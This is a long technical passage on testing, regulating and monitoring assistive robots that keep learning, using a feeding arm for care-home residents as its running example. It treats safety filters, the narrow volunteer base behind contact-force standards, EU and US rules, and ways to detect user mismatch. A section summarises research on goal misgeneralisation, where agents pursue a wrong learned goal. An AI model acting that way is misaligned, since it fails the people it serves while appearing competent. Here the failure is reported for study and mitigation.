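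A gate that runs every night also gives bad updates many chances to pass. If a candidate must complete 20 bites in a row with a test dummy whose movements vary at random, one that fails one bite in five passes with probability $0.8^{20}$, about 1.2%. If the robot produces an equally bad candidate every night for 30 nights, the chance that at least one passes is about 29%. A longer test would reduce this risk, as would requiring staff to investigate after several failures.

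The tests can also carry over the training group's habits. If they came from the eight people's meals, one test will show a motionless person and require the arm to withdraw. A candidate that has learned to keep offering food to the resident who cannot lean will fail that test, and the gate will reject the correction that resident needs. For this resident's add-on, a person should replace that test and keep the tests that apply to everyone, such as stopping on command.

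### A filter on every command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. If $a_\pi$ is the command from the policy, the filter solves

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h\big(f(x,a)\big)\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x).$$

Here $A$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out, $x$ is the current situation, including the person's position, and $f$ predicts the next situation. The function $h$, which engineers call a control barrier function, gives the safety margin, which is negative when the situation is unsafe. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin the robot may use up in one step. If the margin starts at $h_0 \ge 0$ and the prediction is right, the margin after $k$ steps is at least $(1-\gamma)^k h_0$, so it never becomes negative.

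For the feeding arm, let $d$ be the distance in centimetres from spoon to lips, and require at least 2 cm until the mouth is open. Then $h = d-2$. Let the spoon approach at $v$ cm/s while the head moves towards it at $w$ cm/s. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.1$, the constraint becomes

$$v \le d-2-w.$$

The spoon may approach at up to 3 cm/s when it is 5 cm from a still head. The filter reduces a policy command of 8 cm/s to 3 cm/s and leaves a command of 2 cm/s unchanged.

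The difficult part is choosing $w$. If the maker assumes that the head could always be coming forward at 5 cm/s, the arm stops advancing 7 cm away. For a resident whose spasms reach 30 cm/s, the same rule stops the arm 32 cm away, which makes feeding impossible. A filter that measures head speed can let the spoon come closer while the head is still, but a spasm may begin between two measurements.

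The filter therefore needs estimates of where the person's lips are, how fast they can move, whether the mouth is open and how much force the person can bear. Some of these come from sensors and some from assumptions about people in general. Natividad and Yeow describe how soft sensors drift and textile electrodes lose contact as a garment shifts, so an estimate can be accurate in one session and degrade over a day of wear. Errors in such estimates lead to errors in the filter. If the lip position estimated from the arm's camera is 3 cm too far away, the 2 cm gap disappears and the spoon touches the face.

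Natividad and Yeow recommend this general arrangement, with a model-based "safety envelope" around the learned component. Engineers can analyse and bound the behaviour of conventional controllers, whereas learned policies are harder to verify or explain to a clinician. The maker also has to decide what the robot does when no command meets the constraint. Stopping is usually right for a feeding arm, but an exoskeleton that stops mid-stride may trip its wearer.

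A safety filter of this kind does not prevent neglect. Withdrawing the spoon increases $h$, so the filter lets the arm withdraw from a hungry resident at every meal. The filter can also distort later learning if the log contains only the filtered commands, so the robot should record each command before and after filtering.

### Whose pain set the contact limits

A filter that limits force needs a maximum value, and makers often look for one in the standards for industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, lists force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. Under the specification, unintended contact with a robot must not go beyond the onset of pain. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's content.

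Some of the limits come from a study at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, commissioned by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. According to DGUV, they fixed each body part in position and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it with steadily rising force. They measured each point three times. ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. Read literally, this means about three-quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at the limit.

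Other limits rest on weaker evidence. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary because they come from unverified data in a literature survey. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also reports that the limits for impacts come from literature surveys. Moving a limit into a newer standard does not add test data, so a maker using ISO 10218:2025 should find out which study supports each value.

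The Mainz group included no children and nobody over 66, while the feeding arm's forty residents are 58 to 93. A later study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded people with diabetes, stroke, or diseases of the nervous system, muscles or bones. There are good ethical reasons not to press on such people until it hurts, but they are the most likely users of feeding arms and exoskeletons.

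Pain may also be the wrong measure for frail people, because the limits assume that pain comes before injury. A resident with nerve damage may feel nothing while the spoon bruises the gum, and thin skin can tear or brittle bones break under a load that a metalworker would barely notice. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* adds that a person's pain threshold varies from one time to another. Children differ from adults in size and proportions, and a young child may be unable to report pain, so scaling down the adult numbers would be guesswork.

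The industrial limits also offer little help for the feeding arm, whose spoon has to touch the mouth. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that ran its own volunteer tests, state that impacts to the head and neck were not allowed. A resident whose head lies against a headrest cannot move away, so a push that would only briefly bump a standing worker can clamp the resident's head in place. The maker should use a soft spoon and motors too weak to press hard, and have clinicians set the force limit instead of adopting an industrial one.

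*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards have also lagged behind the technology.

### What the law requires of machines that keep learning

In the EU, the maker's duties depend partly on whether the robot is a machine or a medical device. The main law for machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes some household appliances, so the maker of a home robot has to find out which rules apply.

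The regulation covers "self-evolving behaviour". Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.

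The manufacturer must also allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina. Ranges based on eight fit adults would be hard to defend under this rule, at least for an exoskeleton, whose wearer is clearly an operator.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that raises the risk enough to require certain new protective measures, so planned learning does not by itself count as one. The European Parliament's summary lists machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need third-party assessment. A manufacturer can therefore avoid one source of regulatory work, as well as a technical risk, by keeping the safety filter fixed while the policy behind it learns.

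The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned change. Under *Recital 128*, changes in a high-risk system that keeps learning are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the original conformity assessment. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The arm that withdraws when a resident is still, and then learns from a log in which still residents never eat, has this kind of loop.

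The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. That list does not include the Act's provision on predetermined changes, so for machines the relevant definition is still the one in the Machinery Regulation.

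In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

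Ståhl and Romani also warn against further narrowing the term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. Under the omnibus, AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience has no safety function. A maker might describe the feeding arm's adaptation that way. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers health, and a program that times bites for someone who has difficulty swallowing could well qualify.

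Under strict conditions, the omnibus also lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A care home could use this provision to check whether the arm serves residents with paralysis worse than other residents, though the provision does not require such checks.

A feeding arm sold to compensate for a disability would normally be a medical device in the EU. Medical devices stay under the AI Act's direct regime, so the August 2028 date applies if an outside body must assess the arm. A model that reaches the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later units of the same model.

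In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. Congress created the legal basis for this in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. It also recommends stating whether changes will happen automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between sites or patients.

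A waiting time that varies from 3 to 30 seconds fits easily into such a plan. Nightly retraining of a whole network is much harder to describe in advance, because the maker would have to state what the retrained network may do and how to test it for each patient. The EU rules create a similar incentive to keep adaptation narrow. But even a fully predictable plan, if it is based on the needs of eight people, can exclude a ninth person whose needs are different.

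### Limits for the feeding arm

The values below are illustrative. Clinicians and tests with residents would have to supply the real ones.

| What may vary | Permitted values | Who or what may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before withdrawing | 3 to 60 seconds | Arm, by up to 5 seconds a day; staff, at once |
| Speed away from the face | 3 to 15 cm/s | Arm, by up to 1 cm/s a day |
| Pause point | 3 to 10 cm from the lips | Arm, by up to 1 cm a day |
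| Side of approach | Left, right or front | Arm, after a carer confirms |
| Signal for "ready" | Lean, open mouth or button | Staff only |
| Where the bite ends | At the lips or inside the mouth | Therapist only |

Learning may not change the force limit, the speed limit near the face, or the rule that the spoon enters only an open mouth. The stop button always works, and the robot always treats a turned head as a refusal. The filter enforces the limits on movement, and neither corrections nor updates can alter its code.

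For the resident who cannot lean, staff choose an open mouth as the signal and set the wait to 20 seconds, and a therapist allows the arm to place food inside the mouth. The arm can then make small changes to its pace from meal to meal. The filter may still be unable to handle a resident with strong spasms. A carer should feed that resident, because relaxing the filter would remove the protection they need most.

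## Testing before release, and why the tests leave behaviour hard to foresee

The limits on the feeding arm stop it from pressing too hard or moving too fast, but an arm that stays within them can still leave someone hungry. To find such failures before release, the maker needs five kinds of test. The first is a trial with people whose data was not used to train the arm, and the second is a trial with simulated people who have varied bodies, abilities and habits. The third is a search for plausible users with whom the arm fails. The fourth covers whole histories of adaptation, in which several users teach the arm in different orders. The fifth is a return to the first user after the others have taught the arm, to check whether it still works for that person.

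Simulated tests should run first, because nobody can get hurt in them. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) treats good results in simulation as a condition for moving to laboratory trials, not as proof that a robot will be reliable in a real home. Tests with held-out people provide the most direct evidence, but less of it than a maker might expect.

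### What thirty people can rule out

Suppose the arm feeds 30 held-out people and serves all of them well. If it would fail a share $p$ of all users, the chance that 30 randomly chosen people include none of them is $(1-p)^{30}$. The largest share that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

The arm could therefore still fail up to about 9.5% of people, or about 950 homes in 10,000. The true share may be far lower, but this test is not enough to show it. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the maker would need to test the arm with 299 people without a failure, and to lower it to 0.1%, it would need 2,995.

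The calculation holds only if the 30 participants are a random sample of future users, and volunteers who can travel to a laboratory are not. If all 30 can lean, the test gives no information about residents who cannot. Even a random sample of 30 will often miss rare kinds of people. A group that makes up 2% of users will be absent from about 55% of such samples.

The failure must also occur during the test. Suppose the arm fails some people only when they are tired, and a single test meal has an even chance of revealing this. The result is then compatible with failure for 19% of people. These figures all describe the policy on the day of the test. After a month of adaptation, each of the 30 people would have an arm that behaves differently, so a claim about the second month requires testing with people who have used the arm for that long.

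### Simulated people

Simulation lets the maker test the robot with people who are too rare to recruit or too frail to volunteer. A simulator for the feeding arm could vary a person's reach, neck strength, speed of opening the mouth, pause between bites, tendency to spasms and signal for hunger. Three values for each trait give 729 simulated people. But if the programmer assumed that every hungry person leans, all 729 will lean, and the arm will pass without being tested on anyone who signals hunger without leaning.

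*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* randomised how its simulated people moved and also varied their strength. For the task of helping a seated person stand, the researchers trained one policy with people at full strength and at a quarter of it, then tested it at four levels of strength. It succeeded in 95.7% of attempts. A policy trained only with full-strength people succeeded in 90.3%, and one trained only with weak people in 94.0%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from including weak people. The range of simulated people was still narrow. They had only two body sizes, and the model of their movement came from recordings of six participants.

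Simulated people can also be too passive. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks often represent the person as a rigid body or replay recorded motion, so a limb does not give way when the robot pushes it. Its simulated person has soft tissue and joints that move under contact, and it measures peak force as well as task success. Tests of a feeding arm also need to measure peak force, because the arm can deliver a bite successfully and still bruise the person's gum. Other simulators vary how people communicate. *HODAgent* (2026) tests humanoids with four simulated personas, including a novice who needs step-by-step guidance and a user who is short of time.

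Before blaming a failure on one kind of user, the maker should check how well the robot works around any moving person. *HARP-Bench* (2026) places robots among active simulated people and counts any collision as a failure. The best of four learned policies succeeded in only 19% of attempts on average.

Scores in simulation also tend to be higher than scores with real people. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to generate people, rooms and robot movements from a short description of a care task. Policies trained on these scenes completed about 90% of the task in simulation and about 80% with 12 real participants, whom the robot bathed or scratched on the forearm. That is a good result for policies trained only in simulation, but the score still fell by about ten points in a test with only two tasks and a small group.

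### Searching for a person who makes the robot fail

Tests on randomly generated simulated people may miss a rare combination of traits, so the maker can search directly for simulated people who make the robot fail. But almost any robot fails if the simulated person can thrash about. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) introduced RIGID, a method of searching for people who cause failures while still moving plausibly.

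Let $q_0$ be the ordinary behaviour of the simulated person, $q$ a changed behaviour, and $R(\pi, q)$ the reward that the robot's policy $\pi$ earns with that person. The search trains $q$ to maximise

$$-R(\pi, q) - \lambda\, D(q \,\Vert\, q_0),$$

where $D$ measures how far the new behaviour departs from the ordinary one. A second network estimates this difference by learning to tell the two apart. With $\lambda = 0$ the simulated person simply sabotages the robot, and with a very large $\lambda$ the person behaves normally. RIGID repeats the search for many values of $\lambda$ and plots each result by how natural the movement is and how badly the robot does. The outer edge of the plot is the natural-adversarial frontier. A smaller area under it means a more robust robot.

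He and colleagues applied this to a simulated arm that scratches an itch, trained in four ways:

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success with the ordinary simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with randomised human behaviour | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, the team's earlier method for inferring a user estimate | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard training, then more training on failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

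The first and last robots both succeeded every time with the ordinary person, but the search found much worse failures in the first. PALM was slightly less robust than standard training, although it had adapted better to unfamiliar simulated people in its own tests. The last robot had an advantage because its extra training and its scoring used the same kind of search.

The team also checked the search against people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used two of the robots normally, and one of the researchers tried to make them fail. At any given level of naturalness, the search had found failures at least as bad as the ones these people caused. The researcher could send one robot into an unstable spin just by extending an arm. That robot was already the less robust of the two on the frontier.

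RIGID's weak point for user shift is that it defines natural movement by how the ordinary simulated person moves. If that person leans when hungry, a hungry person who sits still may count as unnatural, and the search will tend to miss the very resident the maker needs to find. The maker could reduce this problem by defining natural movement from recordings of people with many different disabilities.

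Another kind of search collects varied failures instead of looking for the worst one. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) sorts failures into a grid by measures such as the distance between two objects and how far the person's control movements stray from the best path. A maker can use the grid to see whether failures cluster around unsteady users. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) made the search more efficient with models that predict how the person and robot will behave, and reproduced failures from the search in real interactions.

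Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, describes the sort of accident that generating test scenarios algorithmically could prevent. A hypothetical robot that moves a pot between sink and stove does well with every participant in a user study, but in a home where the stove is far from the sink, it drops the pot and spills the boiling water.

In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), an AI agent reads the program that controls the robot and proposes changes, so far to scenes and tasks, that are likely to make the program fail. A similar agent could read the feeding arm's settings and propose residents likely to cause failures, but the weights of a neural network are much harder to read than program code.

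### Whole histories and the return to the first person

The tests above examine the arm as it is on one day. To test how adaptation might change it, the maker can script several simulated residents who correct the arm in different ways, run weeks of meals and updates, and score the arm with every resident after each session. Separate runs should order the sessions differently, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

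Three users with four sessions each can come in

$$\frac{12!}{4!\,4!\,4!} = 34{,}650$$

orders, and each may yield a different policy. At an hour per simulated history, one computer would need almost four years to run them all. A fourth user with four sessions would raise the number to about 63 million.

The maker can run a random sample instead. If 300 random orders produce no failure, then at 95% confidence at most about 1% of all orders would fail, but that could still be some 340 orders. Orders on a real ward aren't random, since the same resident may always eat first, so the maker should also test the orders that the ward expects. Counting orders also understates the variety, because people change their corrections in response to what the arm has just learned from someone else.

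Each history should end with a return to the first person. Suppose resident A teaches the arm, followed by B and C. The tester scores the arm with A just before B starts and again after C has finished. The second score must come before A makes new corrections, which would hide the damage. With a real resident, the tester should also run a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy saved after A finished teaching and before B started. If the checkpoint now serves A badly too, the likely cause is a change in A rather than what the arm learned from B and C.

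*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large loss of this kind, although it involves instructions instead of people. The benchmark has 312 simulated household tasks and 37 preferences, such as keeping away from part of a table or picking up a mug by its handle. It gives one score for whether the robot completes the task and another for how well it satisfies the preference. Before any training on preferences, the strongest policy tested completed every task that came with a preference about technique, but scored only 25% on satisfying those preferences.

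Li and colleagues then trained the policy in two ways. The version that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards completed only 52% of tasks that had no preference attached, while the version that learned both together completed 91%. On tasks with preferences about movement, however, the version that learned both together succeeded 67% of the time, against 90% for a version trained on preferences alone. That preference-only version transferred poorly to new layouts, where its overall task success fell from 85% to 37%.

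A good score on *LIBERO-PeRM* is therefore evidence that a robot can carry out a stated preference. The benchmark does not test whether the robot can infer a preference from a person's behaviour or follow one that changes. A feeding arm could do very well on such a benchmark and still misread a silent resident at every meal. When two preferences conflict, *LIBERO-PeRM* gives credit for satisfying either, so it does not test whether the robot notices the conflict or asks the user about it. It also involves no real robot and no long-term use.

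### Equal scores, different rules

More tests of the same kind may not help if several rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose the feeding arm's camera captures both the head and the mouth, and all eight people in the training group open their mouths as they lean. One policy might complete the bite when the person leans, and another when the mouth opens. Both score 95% with the eight, and more meals with those people won't reveal the difference. With the resident who cannot lean, the first policy withdraws the spoon, while the second feeds the person normally.

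*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Those models can behave very differently in use, and something as arbitrary as a random seed may determine which one the maker gets.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained one type of policy four times to make a real robot arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. All four runs used the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in the random seed, which affected the order of the examples and the noise in training. The policies' errors on unseen demonstrations differed by about 1%. On the robot, one policy started moving the arm in all ten attempts, and the others did so in six, three and two.

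Some of that spread may be noise, because ten attempts is a small sample. In the companion study *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), another policy trained on 200 demonstrations succeeded in seven of ten attempts, then in only two of ten when retested six days later. But when Cowling compared the four seeds across all amounts of training data, they differed by more than chance would usually produce.

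The demonstrator always moved, so the demonstrations could not have revealed the failure to start. Similarly, the feeding arm's records include no hungry person who sits still.

A policy can ignore the evidence that should decide its action. *LangForce* (2026) compares a robot model that receives instructions with one that sees only camera images. Their training errors were close, at 0.08 and 0.13, which suggests that the images were usually enough to identify the task. In scenes that looked different, the model without instructions almost never succeeded. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that extra data reduces such shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. For the arm, that means adding data from people whose leaning is not tied to hunger.

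A maker can make some use of underspecification by training several versions and looking for simulated people with whom they behave differently. Such differences point to behaviour that the training data did not settle. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained from different seeds learned different ways to insert a peg. The researchers chose among them by adding noise to their actions in simulation, and the policies that coped best also tended to do well on the real robot. Comparing versions will not expose a wrong rule that all of them have learned.

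### The research on goal misgeneralisation

AI safety researchers have studied an especially clear form of the problem in video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They took the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who published further examples in 2022.

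This failure calls for a different fix from ordinary incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that methods which normally improve performance on new data may be useless or even harmful if the system is pursuing the wrong goal. Better motor control, for example, would make the feeding arm move more smoothly but would not stop it from withdrawing the spoon from a hungry resident.

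In the coin game, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour. Later results in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) are less encouraging. The study used three maze games in which a wrong goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is, nearly always led to the right behaviour. With standard training on random levels, the wrong goal persisted in two of the games until the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10% of levels. In the third, about 1% was enough.

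A theorem in the same paper helps explain why rare cases have so little effect. Let performance run from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training cases in which the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if a hungry person sits still at one meal in 100, an arm that withdraws from all such people loses at most one percentage point of average performance.

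Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance. In theory, an ideal version of this training removes the problem for every case the adversary can generate. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the adversarial methods they tried worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, while random training needed 10%. In the most complex game, though, one of these methods did worse than random training because it misjudged how well the agent could have done. An adversary that only replays existing levels also cannot help if none of those levels distinguishes the goals. The feeding arm's maker still has to include a motionless hungry person in the simulator and ensure that the reward counts withdrawing the spoon from that person as a mistake.

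### Can people predict the robot?

A carer who can foresee what the arm will do can step in before the spoon moves away. The maker can test whether carers can do this by pausing a recording of a meal and asking them what the arm will do next. It could also try to teach carers the arm's policy, though there is little evidence on how to do so.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 adults the policies of two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and avoid squares that carried a penalty, and the other could save energy by picking up a skateboard. Participants watched demonstrations, predicted the robot's path in new layouts and received feedback. One group did only this, a second also explained its predictions, and a third corrected wrong paths and explained the errors. Thirty participants returned for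 another test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly by the second test while the other group got slightly worse. These differences could easily have been due to chance, though Narayan sees a sign of better retention. With 8 to 12 people left in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect, and it gives a maker no sound basis for choosing one form of training over another. In the first test, people found the taxi much easier to predict than the skateboard robot, whose penalties were more finely balanced, so predictability depends on the policy as well as on the teaching.

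Both robots had fixed policies, but the feeding arm keeps learning, and what carers have been taught about it goes out of date when its behaviour changes. Suppose carers correctly predict 90% of its actions, and an update then changes the action in 30% of situations, spread evenly over those they predicted correctly and those they did not. Carers who still expect the old behaviour will be right about 63% of the time, and may be as confident as before. The maker should repeat the prediction test after large updates and tell carers which situations have changed.

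### When adaptation corrects a poor start

An adapting robot does not have to suit everyone on the first day, because it can improve with use. A robot arm that cannot adapt and withdraws from a motionless resident will keep doing so for years, while one that adapts may stop after a few corrections. A test that penalised every change in behaviour would reject the adapting arm even though its behaviour had improved.

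The robot that helps people stand is an example of how a little real data might improve a policy trained in simulation. When the researchers first tried the robot on a manikin, its arms rose towards the manikin's armpits but did not reliably get high enough. After further training on five real demonstrations, lasting under six and a half minutes in total, the robot helped an able-bodied volunteer to stand. Those demonstrations came from someone else, so the robot had not adapted to the volunteer. The researchers did not try the earlier policy on the volunteer, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

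A test of adaptation needs that comparison. The tester gives the same person two versions of the arm, one that keeps learning and one that stays frozen as it was on the first day, and assigns meals to them at random. Let $J(\pi, u)$ be how well policy $\pi$ serves person $u$. The gain from adaptation at time $t$ is

$$G_t = J(\pi_t, u_t) - J(\pi_0, u_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the adapted policy, $\pi_0$ the frozen one and $u_t$ the person as they are at that time. Comparing the adapted arm only with its own first day would also count whatever the person had learned about using it.

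| Frozen arm | Adapting arm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays poor | Improves | Adaptation is correcting a poor start |
| Stays good | Gets worse | The policy is drifting in a harmful direction |
| Improves | Improves equally | The person is learning to use the arm |
| Gets worse | Stays good | The person is changing and the arm is keeping up |

The tester should also count the failures at every meal. If a resident wants 20 bites at each of ten meals, an arm whose success rate rises steadily from 20% to 90% misses 90 bites, while an arm that stays at 85% misses 30. The first arm looks better if the tester scores only the tenth meal. The tester also needs scores for the other residents who share the policy.

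If every bite were independent, ten meals with each version would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. The real margin is wider because bites within a meal resemble each other. Staff should be free to end the comparison early and feed the resident themselves if either version keeps failing. Harmful drift can take months to appear, so even a careful trial of a few weeks may end while the arm is still improving.

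## Detecting that a person does not fit the robot's expectations

Even a careful trial covers only the people who took part in it. When the feeding arm is used with a resident unlike any of them, it can still compare its predictions of what the resident will do or want with what happens. Its model of the resident is probably accurate if the errors stay small, and probably wrong if they grow and persist.

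The usefulness of this check depends on what the robot predicts. PALM's movement predictions stay accurate even while the resident who cannot lean goes hungry. At the same meal, a prediction of where a carer would move the spoon could be badly wrong, but the robot can detect this error only if a carer moves the spoon.

### Why copies of a policy can agree and be wrong

A common way to measure a robot's uncertainty without waiting for the person is to run several separately trained copies of its policy, called an ensemble, and check how much they disagree. The copies tend to disagree more where training data were scarce.

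Let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the copies' predictions, $\bar f$ their average and $y$ the truth. Their average squared error is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the disagreement, which the robot can calculate without knowing $y$. The term before it is the error that all the copies share, which the robot cannot infer from the disagreement. Suppose five copies put the chance that a motionless resident wants the next bite at 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, but the resident does want it, so $y = 1$. The shared error is 0.9025 and the disagreement is 0.0002. The copies agree because they all learned from the same eight people, so an alarm based on disagreement would not go off.

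Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar failure in a simulation with no people in it. They trained three models to predict the camera's view after a robot pushed a block, then changed the simulated world partway through a run. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, while disagreement among the models fell by 23%. An alarm based on disagreement flagged 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs in which nothing had changed. Disagreement rose most, by 13%, when only the lighting changed.

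When Khan and Šiljak removed the block's motion in recent frames from the input, the error changed by a few percent at most, so the models were making almost no use of it. Friction had never varied in training, so the models were not trained to infer it. Likewise, none of the eight people sat still while hungry, so the arm was not trained to recognize what besides stillness distinguishes having finished from hunger. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, though they did not test one. Their three models also had far less training than the published model they were based on.

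Disagreement is more useful when the input is unfamiliar, as when a resident sits in a low wheelchair. It also ranked the errors of one-step-ahead predictions fairly well under familiar conditions. On the slippery floor, however, disagreement did not rise, while the gap between the predicted and actual camera views doubled.

Measuring unfamiliarity directly has the same weakness as measuring disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a robot that asks an expert for the right action only in situations far from those the expert has already labelled. This cut the number of questions by up to 65% compared with earlier methods. But a motionless resident looks like hundreds of recorded moments when someone had finished eating, so the arm would not ask.

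### An interval that widens when the person disagrees

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use people's corrections to measure the robot's uncertainty during use. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts a prediction interval around each action the robot plans. The interval is meant to contain the action the person would choose a stated share of the time. Whenever the person supplies that action, called a label, the robot updates the interval:

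$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{g}{p}\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $q_t$ is the distance from the planned action to the edge of the interval at step $t$. The value of $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The target share of misses is $\alpha$, the step size is $g$, and $p$ is the probability that the person supplies a label at that step. Without a label, $q$ stays the same.

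With $g = 0.01$, $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, a miss widens the interval by $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, and a hit narrows it by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. Nine hits offset one miss, so the width is steady when one label in ten is a miss. If labels arrive at one step in five, dividing by $p$ makes each count five times as much, which makes up for the missing labels. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) identifies this as inverse probability weighting, a standard statistical method for handling missing data.

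If the feeding arm measures in metres, those changes are 4.5 cm and 0.5 cm. Suppose $q$ starts at 1 cm, the arm asks for help once $q$ exceeds 7 cm, and the carer of the resident who cannot lean always wants the spoon 10 cm closer than the arm plans. The first correction is a miss and raises $q$ to 5.5 cm. The second raises it to 10 cm, and the arm starts asking for help. If the arm receives a label for one bite in five, this takes about ten bites on average.

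If the carer answers every question, $p$ becomes 1 and the steps shrink to 0.9 cm for a miss and 0.1 cm for a hit. Then $q$ moves between 9.9 and 10.8 cm, with nine hits for every miss, so the interval meets its 10% target exactly. The arm still plans to stop the spoon 10 cm short at every bite, because the interval only measures how wrong the arm may be. Correcting the arm requires retraining or a change of settings. Zhao and colleagues also scaled $g$ to the largest recent error, so their intervals moved less regularly than in this example.

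They first tested the method in simulation, with a robot that moved a cup to where a scripted expert wanted it. The expert volunteered a label at 20% of steps and changed the goal partway through.

| | ConformalDAgger | Ensemble method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with expert input, before the change | about 20% | about 20% |
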